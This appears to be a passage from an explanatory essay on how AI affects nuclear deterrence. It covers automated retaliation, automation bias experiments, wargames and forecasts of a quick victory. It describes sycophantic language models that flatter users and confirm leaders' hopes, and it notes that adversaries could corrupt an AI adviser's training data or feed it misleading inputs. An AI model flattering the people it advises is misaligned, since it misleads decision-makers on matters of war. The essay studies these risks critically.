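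Some governments have more reason than others to take the risk. Horowitz expects the temptation to depend mainly on how much a state doubts that it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. That makes North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, more likely than the United States to consider automation. Autocrats who fear a coup may also trust a machine more than their own officers. Russia has shown unusual interest in nuclear weapons without crews, including Poseidon, an underwater drone that Putin described in 2018. Experts disagree about how close Poseidon is to deployment.

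A state that fears a surprise attack would automate its retaliation, as the Soviet Union did. Schwartz and Horowitz think a state that is losing a conventional war might go further and automate a threat to use nuclear weapons first. They suggest that other nuclear-armed states could reduce their own need for automatic retaliation by making sure their forces would survive an attack. Governments could also threaten sanctions against any state that builds such a system.

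### Seeming undeterrable

A government would usually do better with an AI that only seems undeterrable. If the rival believes the AI cannot be deterred and gives way, the government gains 10 whether the belief is true or false. If the rival stands firm, a government that was bluffing can give way and lose 10, while one whose AI really is undeterrable goes to war and loses 90.

A real machine is worth building only if it is much more convincing than a fake. Suppose a fake would work half the time, so that its average value is zero. A real machine that worked 90% of the time would also have an average value of zero, because the wars in the other 10% would cancel out the gains. Even if it never fired by accident, the real machine would have to work more than 90% of the time to be the better choice.

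A government would do best with an AI that rivals believe cannot be deterred but that it can secretly switch off. Someone would have to know about the switch, and the government would have to hide it from its other officers or trust them not to reveal it. A rival that learned of the switch would expect the government to use it. If a rival caught the government lying, the government's later claims would be less convincing, including true ones.

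Leaving it unclear whether a system can act without a human may have fewer drawbacks than building one that can, or claiming to have built one. Russia already does something like this with Perimeter. Its commanders confirm that the system exists, and a Russian news report translated in *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* says it has been modernised, but outsiders don't know how much it can do without a human. A rival that thinks full automation is unlikely may still be cautious, and Russia's leaders can choose not to fire.

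Widespread bluffing would be most dangerous for a state that had really built an undeterrable AI. Suppose only one in ten governments that announced such an AI had one. A rival that couldn't tell which announcements were true would give each a 10% chance of being true, below the 20% at which it should give way. The rival would stand firm every time, and in one case out of ten the AI would fire.

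## Does AI advice change how easily human leaders are deterred?

Most governments intend to leave the decision to fight to humans, but those humans may consult an AI's assessment first. The AI's advice may then determine whether an adversary's threat deters them.

In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) argue that researchers and regulators have concentrated on AI used to fight wars and neglected AI used to help decide whether to start them. A consultancy and contractors for US special forces have reportedly tested systems that predict enemy attacks. Erskine and Miller think leaders will inevitably use such systems more directly, though they admit this is speculation.

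### How readily people follow AI advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested automation bias, or uncritical trust in a machine's output, in a military setting. The participants were about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States.

Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they saw ten aircraft with partly or completely hidden features and had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each. In most rounds, a human analyst or an algorithm then gave an opinion, which the researchers had made right or wrong at random. They described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in training. Participants could then change their answer.

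People switched answers after getting advice 23% of the time. If right and wrong advice were equally common, about half of it would have agreed with their first answer. If people switched only when the adviser contradicted them, they did so in almost half of those cases.

People did not simply prefer machines. They switched most often for a well-trained human analyst, and preferred the algorithm only when the adviser was still in training. How often they adopted the algorithm's answer also depended on how much they already knew about AI:

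| Background in AI | Switched at the lowest level | Switched at the peak | Switched at the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI overestimate their understanding of it. People who had correctly identified every practice aircraft switched to the algorithm's answer 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had identified none. Some of the advice was right, so switching wasn't always a mistake. Among people with little confidence in their own ability, those who knew more about AI made better use of it.

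The researchers chose a task that fairly junior personnel do, identifying aircraft in seven seconds, so their results are better evidence about the officers whose reports reach a leader than about the leader. AI Frontiers argues that political leaders are far too confident in their own judgement to follow an AI's advice against it. That may be true of the final decision, but such leaders can still rely on an intelligence estimate that an analyst copied from an AI.

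Officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges generally trusted AI in a survey experiment by Paul Lushenko, but their trust depended on conditions such as non-lethal use, precision, human oversight and international regulation. Erskine summarises the experiment in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*. In a crisis, the officers might check an AI's work less carefully than their survey answers suggest.

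### Too much trust, then too little

Horowitz argues that people often expect more from a new technology at first than it can deliver, and that automation bias is most dangerous at this stage. He cites an experiment in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed events it failed to flag, and followed its wrong recommendations even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

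Accidents and disappointments then produce a "trust gap", in which people trust the technology less than they should. Early in the American Civil War, for example, Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though better breech-loading ones were ready for use. Finally, as people gain experience with the technology, their expectations come to match its performance.

Trusting a faulty AI or ignoring an accurate one can weaken a serious threat. Suppose leaders will attack if they think the chance of punishment is below 10%, and the real chance is 20%. A leader who trusts a faulty AI's estimate of 5% will attack. So will a leader who believes the chance is 5% and ignores an accurate AI's warning that it is higher.

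The American military may be in the first stage. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI affects its users' judgement. A former senior official who had worked on AI for combat suggested that the rush to deploy it might explain the lack of monitoring.

Horowitz's stages are a conceptual model, and he notes that some technologies skip the early excitement. Advice about going to war may also never reach the third stage. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, compare such advice with encryption. When a code fails, the enemy reads the messages and acts on them, which can reveal the failure. When a leader follows an AI's recommendation to strike pre-emptively, nobody can find out what would have happened without the strike. A leader could follow bad advice, win the war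 and trust the AI even more next time.

### Forecasts of a quick victory

An AI that predicts an easy victory raises B, the gain a leader expects from acting. Suppose victory is worth 20 and the leader's staff put the chance of winning at 50%, so B is 10. With C at 90, the threshold is 10%. If an AI puts the chance of winning at 80%, B rises to 16 and the threshold to 15%. A threat that the leader considers 12% likely to be carried out would then no longer deter them, even though the adversary had done nothing to weaken it.

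The same forecast may lower C, the loss from punishment, because a short war leaves the enemy less time to retaliate. If the forecast also halves C, the threshold rises to 26%.

People made this mistake before the First World War, when, according to AI Frontiers, many believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker. That belief helped to hasten the outbreak of war in 1914, but the new technologies turned out to favour the defence. AI Frontiers describes a similar belief today that AI favours the side that strikes first.

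The most dangerous forecast would be that an attack could destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before they were launched. If an AI persuaded a leader that such an attack would prevent 90% of the retaliation, C would fall from 90 to 9 and the threshold would rise to 53%. Geist and Lohn examined this problem for mobile missile launchers in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018). A launcher can move while a warhead is in flight, so even if an attacker knew exactly where it was and fired submarine missiles with a ten-minute flight time, it would take three large nuclear warheads to cover the area the launcher might have reached. AI cannot shorten that flight, but a leader who wrongly believed AI had solved the problem would be harder to deter until the retaliation arrived.

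An honest AI could just as well make a leader easier to deter. If it put the chance of victory at 30%, B would fall to 6 and the threshold to about 6%. Human staffs have often been too optimistic about wars their leaders wanted, and an AI with no career to protect might be more willing to disappoint those leaders. But the record of AI forecasts suggests that it might also be overconfident about whether a hard task can succeed.

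### How determined is the adversary?

Advice about the adversary's resolve can raise or lower p, the leader's estimate of the chance of punishment. The effect may depend on which AI model gives the advice. In Payne's simulated crises, GPT-5.2 sometimes showed what he calls an optimism bias, which he compares to human wishful thinking. A government advised by such a model might dismiss a warning that another model would take seriously.

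An adviser can underestimate a threat without being biased. Suppose one crisis in 50 ends in war, and a particular kind of troop movement is four times as common in those crises as in others. An AI that saw the movement and combined these facts correctly would put the chance of war at only about 8%. A leader willing to attack when the chance of war is below 10% would go ahead on that advice, though the same troops might have frightened an unadvised leader into holding back. The adversary could push the AI's estimate past 10% only by doing something that governments rarely do unless they mean to fight.

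Modelling a particular adversary is harder still. In June 2026, NATO defence attachés took part in an Arctic wargame in which AI modelled the opponent. NSI's report on the game, *Playing the Adversary* (2026), concludes that future systems need to include the opponent's leadership dynamics, institutional constraints and strategic culture to behave realistically. An AI without them would have little basis for judging whether a president who had promised voters to stand firm would do so.

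The adversary can also try to deceive the AI. Geist and Lohn report that many of the specialists in AI and nuclear security at three RAND workshops in 2017 worried that an enemy could hack an AI adviser, corrupt its training data or feed it misleading information. A weak state might arrange its forces in a pattern that it knew the AI associated with preparations for war. This would raise p and deter the leader even if the state did not intend to fight. An attacker could use the same methods to hide a real attack.

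Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, whose work Erskine summarises, think AI could also help leaders recognise that an opponent may be acting out of fear, and that their own actions may have contributed to that fear. This would make restraint look safer. In the earlier example, expecting a 20% chance of attack even after holding back raised the threshold to 28%. If the AI's analysis lowers that expectation to 5%, the threshold falls to 14.5%, so the same threat is more likely to work. Wheeler and Holmes base their argument on theory and thought experiments about past crises, and they warn that over-reliance on data could displace the personal contact through which leaders build trust.

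### A rival whose use of AI is unknown

Leaders may also have to judge how much an opponent depends on AI. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, tested this in a game in early 2023 and reported the results in *Algorithmic Stability*. All 29 players had at least ten years of national security experience. They advised a fictional nuclear-armed state whose ally was in a territorial dispute with a nuclear-armed rival.

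CSIS randomly split the players into two groups and gave them identical briefings, except that only one group learned the extent of the rival's AI capabilities. Neither group knew that CSIS had scripted the rival's moves, which escalated from a crisis to limited missile strikes and then to widespread conventional attacks.

In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, economic, informational and military options. Average severity did not differ significantly between players who knew about the rival's AI and players who did not. Those who knew chose the mildest signals more often (10 times versus 4) because they expected the AI to detect them. Those who did not know chose more mid-level responses (60% versus 36%), partly to test how the rival would react.

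The groups differed significantly only after the widespread attacks in the third round. Players who knew about the rival's AI chose limited strikes, while the others chose a stronger conventional response, hoping to end the conflict. The two groups gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk throughout.

CSIS concluded that AI is not inherently escalatory, but 29 players are too few to support that, because only a very large difference between the groups would have shown up. The one significant difference is also weak evidence, because CSIS reported about six comparisons, and at least one of six would reach significance by chance about a quarter of the time. The players also received no AI advice. The simulations therefore offer only a hint that uncertainty about a rival's AI makes experienced people respond more forcefully once fighting has begun.

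### AI advisers that agree with the leader

Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. This matters for deterrence because Lebow found that leaders who badly need a success persuade themselves that the adversary will back down. A sycophantic model would confirm that belief, which a good adviser would challenge.

Suppose a leader puts the chance of punishment at 8%, while the evidence supports 14%. If an independent adviser reports 14%, the leader settles on the average of 11%, which is enough to deter an attack. If a flattering adviser reports 8%, the leader attacks with more confidence than before. Flattery can also make a bluff more effective, because a flattering adviser would agree with a frightened leader who overestimates the chance of punishment.

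Users may not notice when an AI flatters them. Schneier's *AI Chatbots and Trust* describes a study in which people thought flattering and objective answers were equally neutral. One user asked about having misled a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, and the model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". People also preferred the flattering answers, so companies have had little incentive to remove them.

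Leaders may be especially exposed to AI advice that tells them what they want to hear. The trade publication TechTarget makes this argument about business executives, whose employees often hide their doubts and whose advisers try to guess the answer they want. The wording of a leader's question can determine the AI's answer. A president who asks an AI to explain why the enemy will back down has already told it what to conclude. Asking how likely the enemy is to fight, and what evidence would show it, makes it easier for the AI to give bad news.

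*Digital Yes-Men*, by Jonathan Kwik, examines sycophantic AI in armed forces. Kwik expects it to reinforce its users' existing biases in the short term and to make whole organisations trust it too much in the long term. He doubts that better design alone can remove sycophancy, so he recommends both adjusting the models and training their users. His argument is theoretical, but armed forces are already building AI assistants. The Dutch army, for example, is developing one called DefGPT, according to the Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* (2025).

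A leader can also get flattering advice from a set of honest AIs. Erskine and Miller point out that the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals, and that each could use a different system and send the president conflicting assessments. Suppose five AIs give honest estimates of the risk that vary around 14%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The lowest of the five will average about 8%, so a president who wants to attack and listens only to the most encouraging AI will usually find an estimate low enough to justify attacking.

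### The options on the screen

An AI that draws up a leader's options can change the decision without forecasting anything. INSS's *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power* observes that military AI filters information and so shapes which options commanders think are feasible.

The simple model assumes that the alternative to attacking is worth zero. If a compromise worth 3 is also available, attacking has to beat 3, so the threshold for deterrence falls from 10% to 7%. If the AI leaves the compromise off its list of options, the threshold returns to 10%, and a threat with an 8% chance of being carried out no longer deters the leader. An AI could also raise the threshold by suggesting a more profitable attack that the staff had not thought of. In either case, the leader still has full control over the choice from the list.

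Karina Vold, one of the researchers in Erskine's project, sees benefits in AI that narrows and ranks courses of action, because tired or emotional commanders may overlook good ones. The US Army has been exploring a similar use. *Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes an experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College in which language models helped test competing plans, and presents this as a way to make such testing faster and more thorough.

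Tests at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, described in its paper *From Strategy to Code*, were less encouraging. When people played a wargame with AI assistance, the AI taught the rules well but applied them inaccurately. When it played a whole game by itself, it told a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. Such an adviser could propose an option that sounds convincing but is impossible to carry out.

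The people who configure an AI adviser also influence the options it offers. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) found that its interventions substantially reduced the escalation and variability reported in earlier studies. A government could use such interventions to make sure its AI always offers a way to back down, though officials who wanted a war could presumably configure it to favor escalation.

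### Does AI give leaders more time?

Leaders with little time to think make larger errors in estimating risk, which can weaken real threats and strengthen bluffs. In the earlier example, the leader's estimates had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the leader wrongly attacked in 16% of cases when the true risk was 15%. If haste doubles the errors, that rises to 31%. When the true risk is only 8%, doubling the errors raises the share of cases in which the leader holds back from 34% to 42%.

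Horowitz responds to fears of faster warfare by arguing that AI could give leaders more time by detecting missile launches sooner. But AI Frontiers describes manoeuvring hypersonic missiles that use AI-enabled navigation to avoid sensors and defences, so the defender detects them later. It estimates that they could cut the time for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Leaders under that pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, many of the most dangerous American proposals came in the first few days, but leaders still had time to reject them.

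A shorter warning time matters less if a state's forces could survive an attack. In the earlier example of pre-emption, a state that would lose 100 if it waited and was attacked was better off waiting only if the chance of an attack was below 30%. If its forces were secure enough to limit that loss to 60, it would be better off waiting at any chance below 50%, so its leaders would have less reason to act on an early and doubtful warning.

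This supports Horowitz's view that states confident they can retaliate will take fewer risks with AI. A less secure state might accept an unreliable warning system because it is fast. Its leaders would then rely most on AI advice when a false warning would do the most harm.

AI could undermine this confidence if it made missile launchers and submarines easier to find. Horowitz doubts that it will do so soon, because an attacker would have to track all the launchers at once and hit them before they moved. Geist and Lohn add that a state might launch early merely because it believed its rival had a tracking system, even if the system did not work.

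### Who feels responsible?

Erskine identifies two ways AI advice might make war seem more permissible, one of which she calls the "risk of misplaced responsibility". Leaders may come to feel that the machine shares responsibility for the decision. They might then give less weight to the expected deaths, so it would take a greater threat to deter them.

The other is the "risk of predicted permissibility", in which an AI gives a single, confident answer to a question that doesn't have one. For example, an AI might report only its average estimate of a nuclear risk and leave out how much higher the true risk could be. Knowing that might have made a cautious leader hold back.

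Sharing political blame with an AI can make a leader slightly harder to deter from starting a crisis, but easier to deter from continuing one after making a public commitment. In the earlier example, a leader with no public commitment who would lose 50 politically from a failed war had a threshold of about 7%. If the AI takes half the blame for the failed war, the threshold rises to 8%. But if the leader has also made a public commitment and would lose 20 by abandoning it, splitting the blame for both the failed war and the abandoned commitment lowers the threshold from 20% to 16%.

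Voters and investigators may also find it harder to establish who was to blame. Sarah Logan, whose work Erskine and Miller describe, notes that democratic governments produce records when they debate going to war, which investigators can later use to hold leaders to account. If an AI's unexplained recommendation replaces part of that debate, investigators may have much less to examine. Leaders who expected this would have less to fear from starting a war that went wrong. Logan suggests borrowing rules of evidence from international criminal law, so that investigators could assign responsibility even without complete records.
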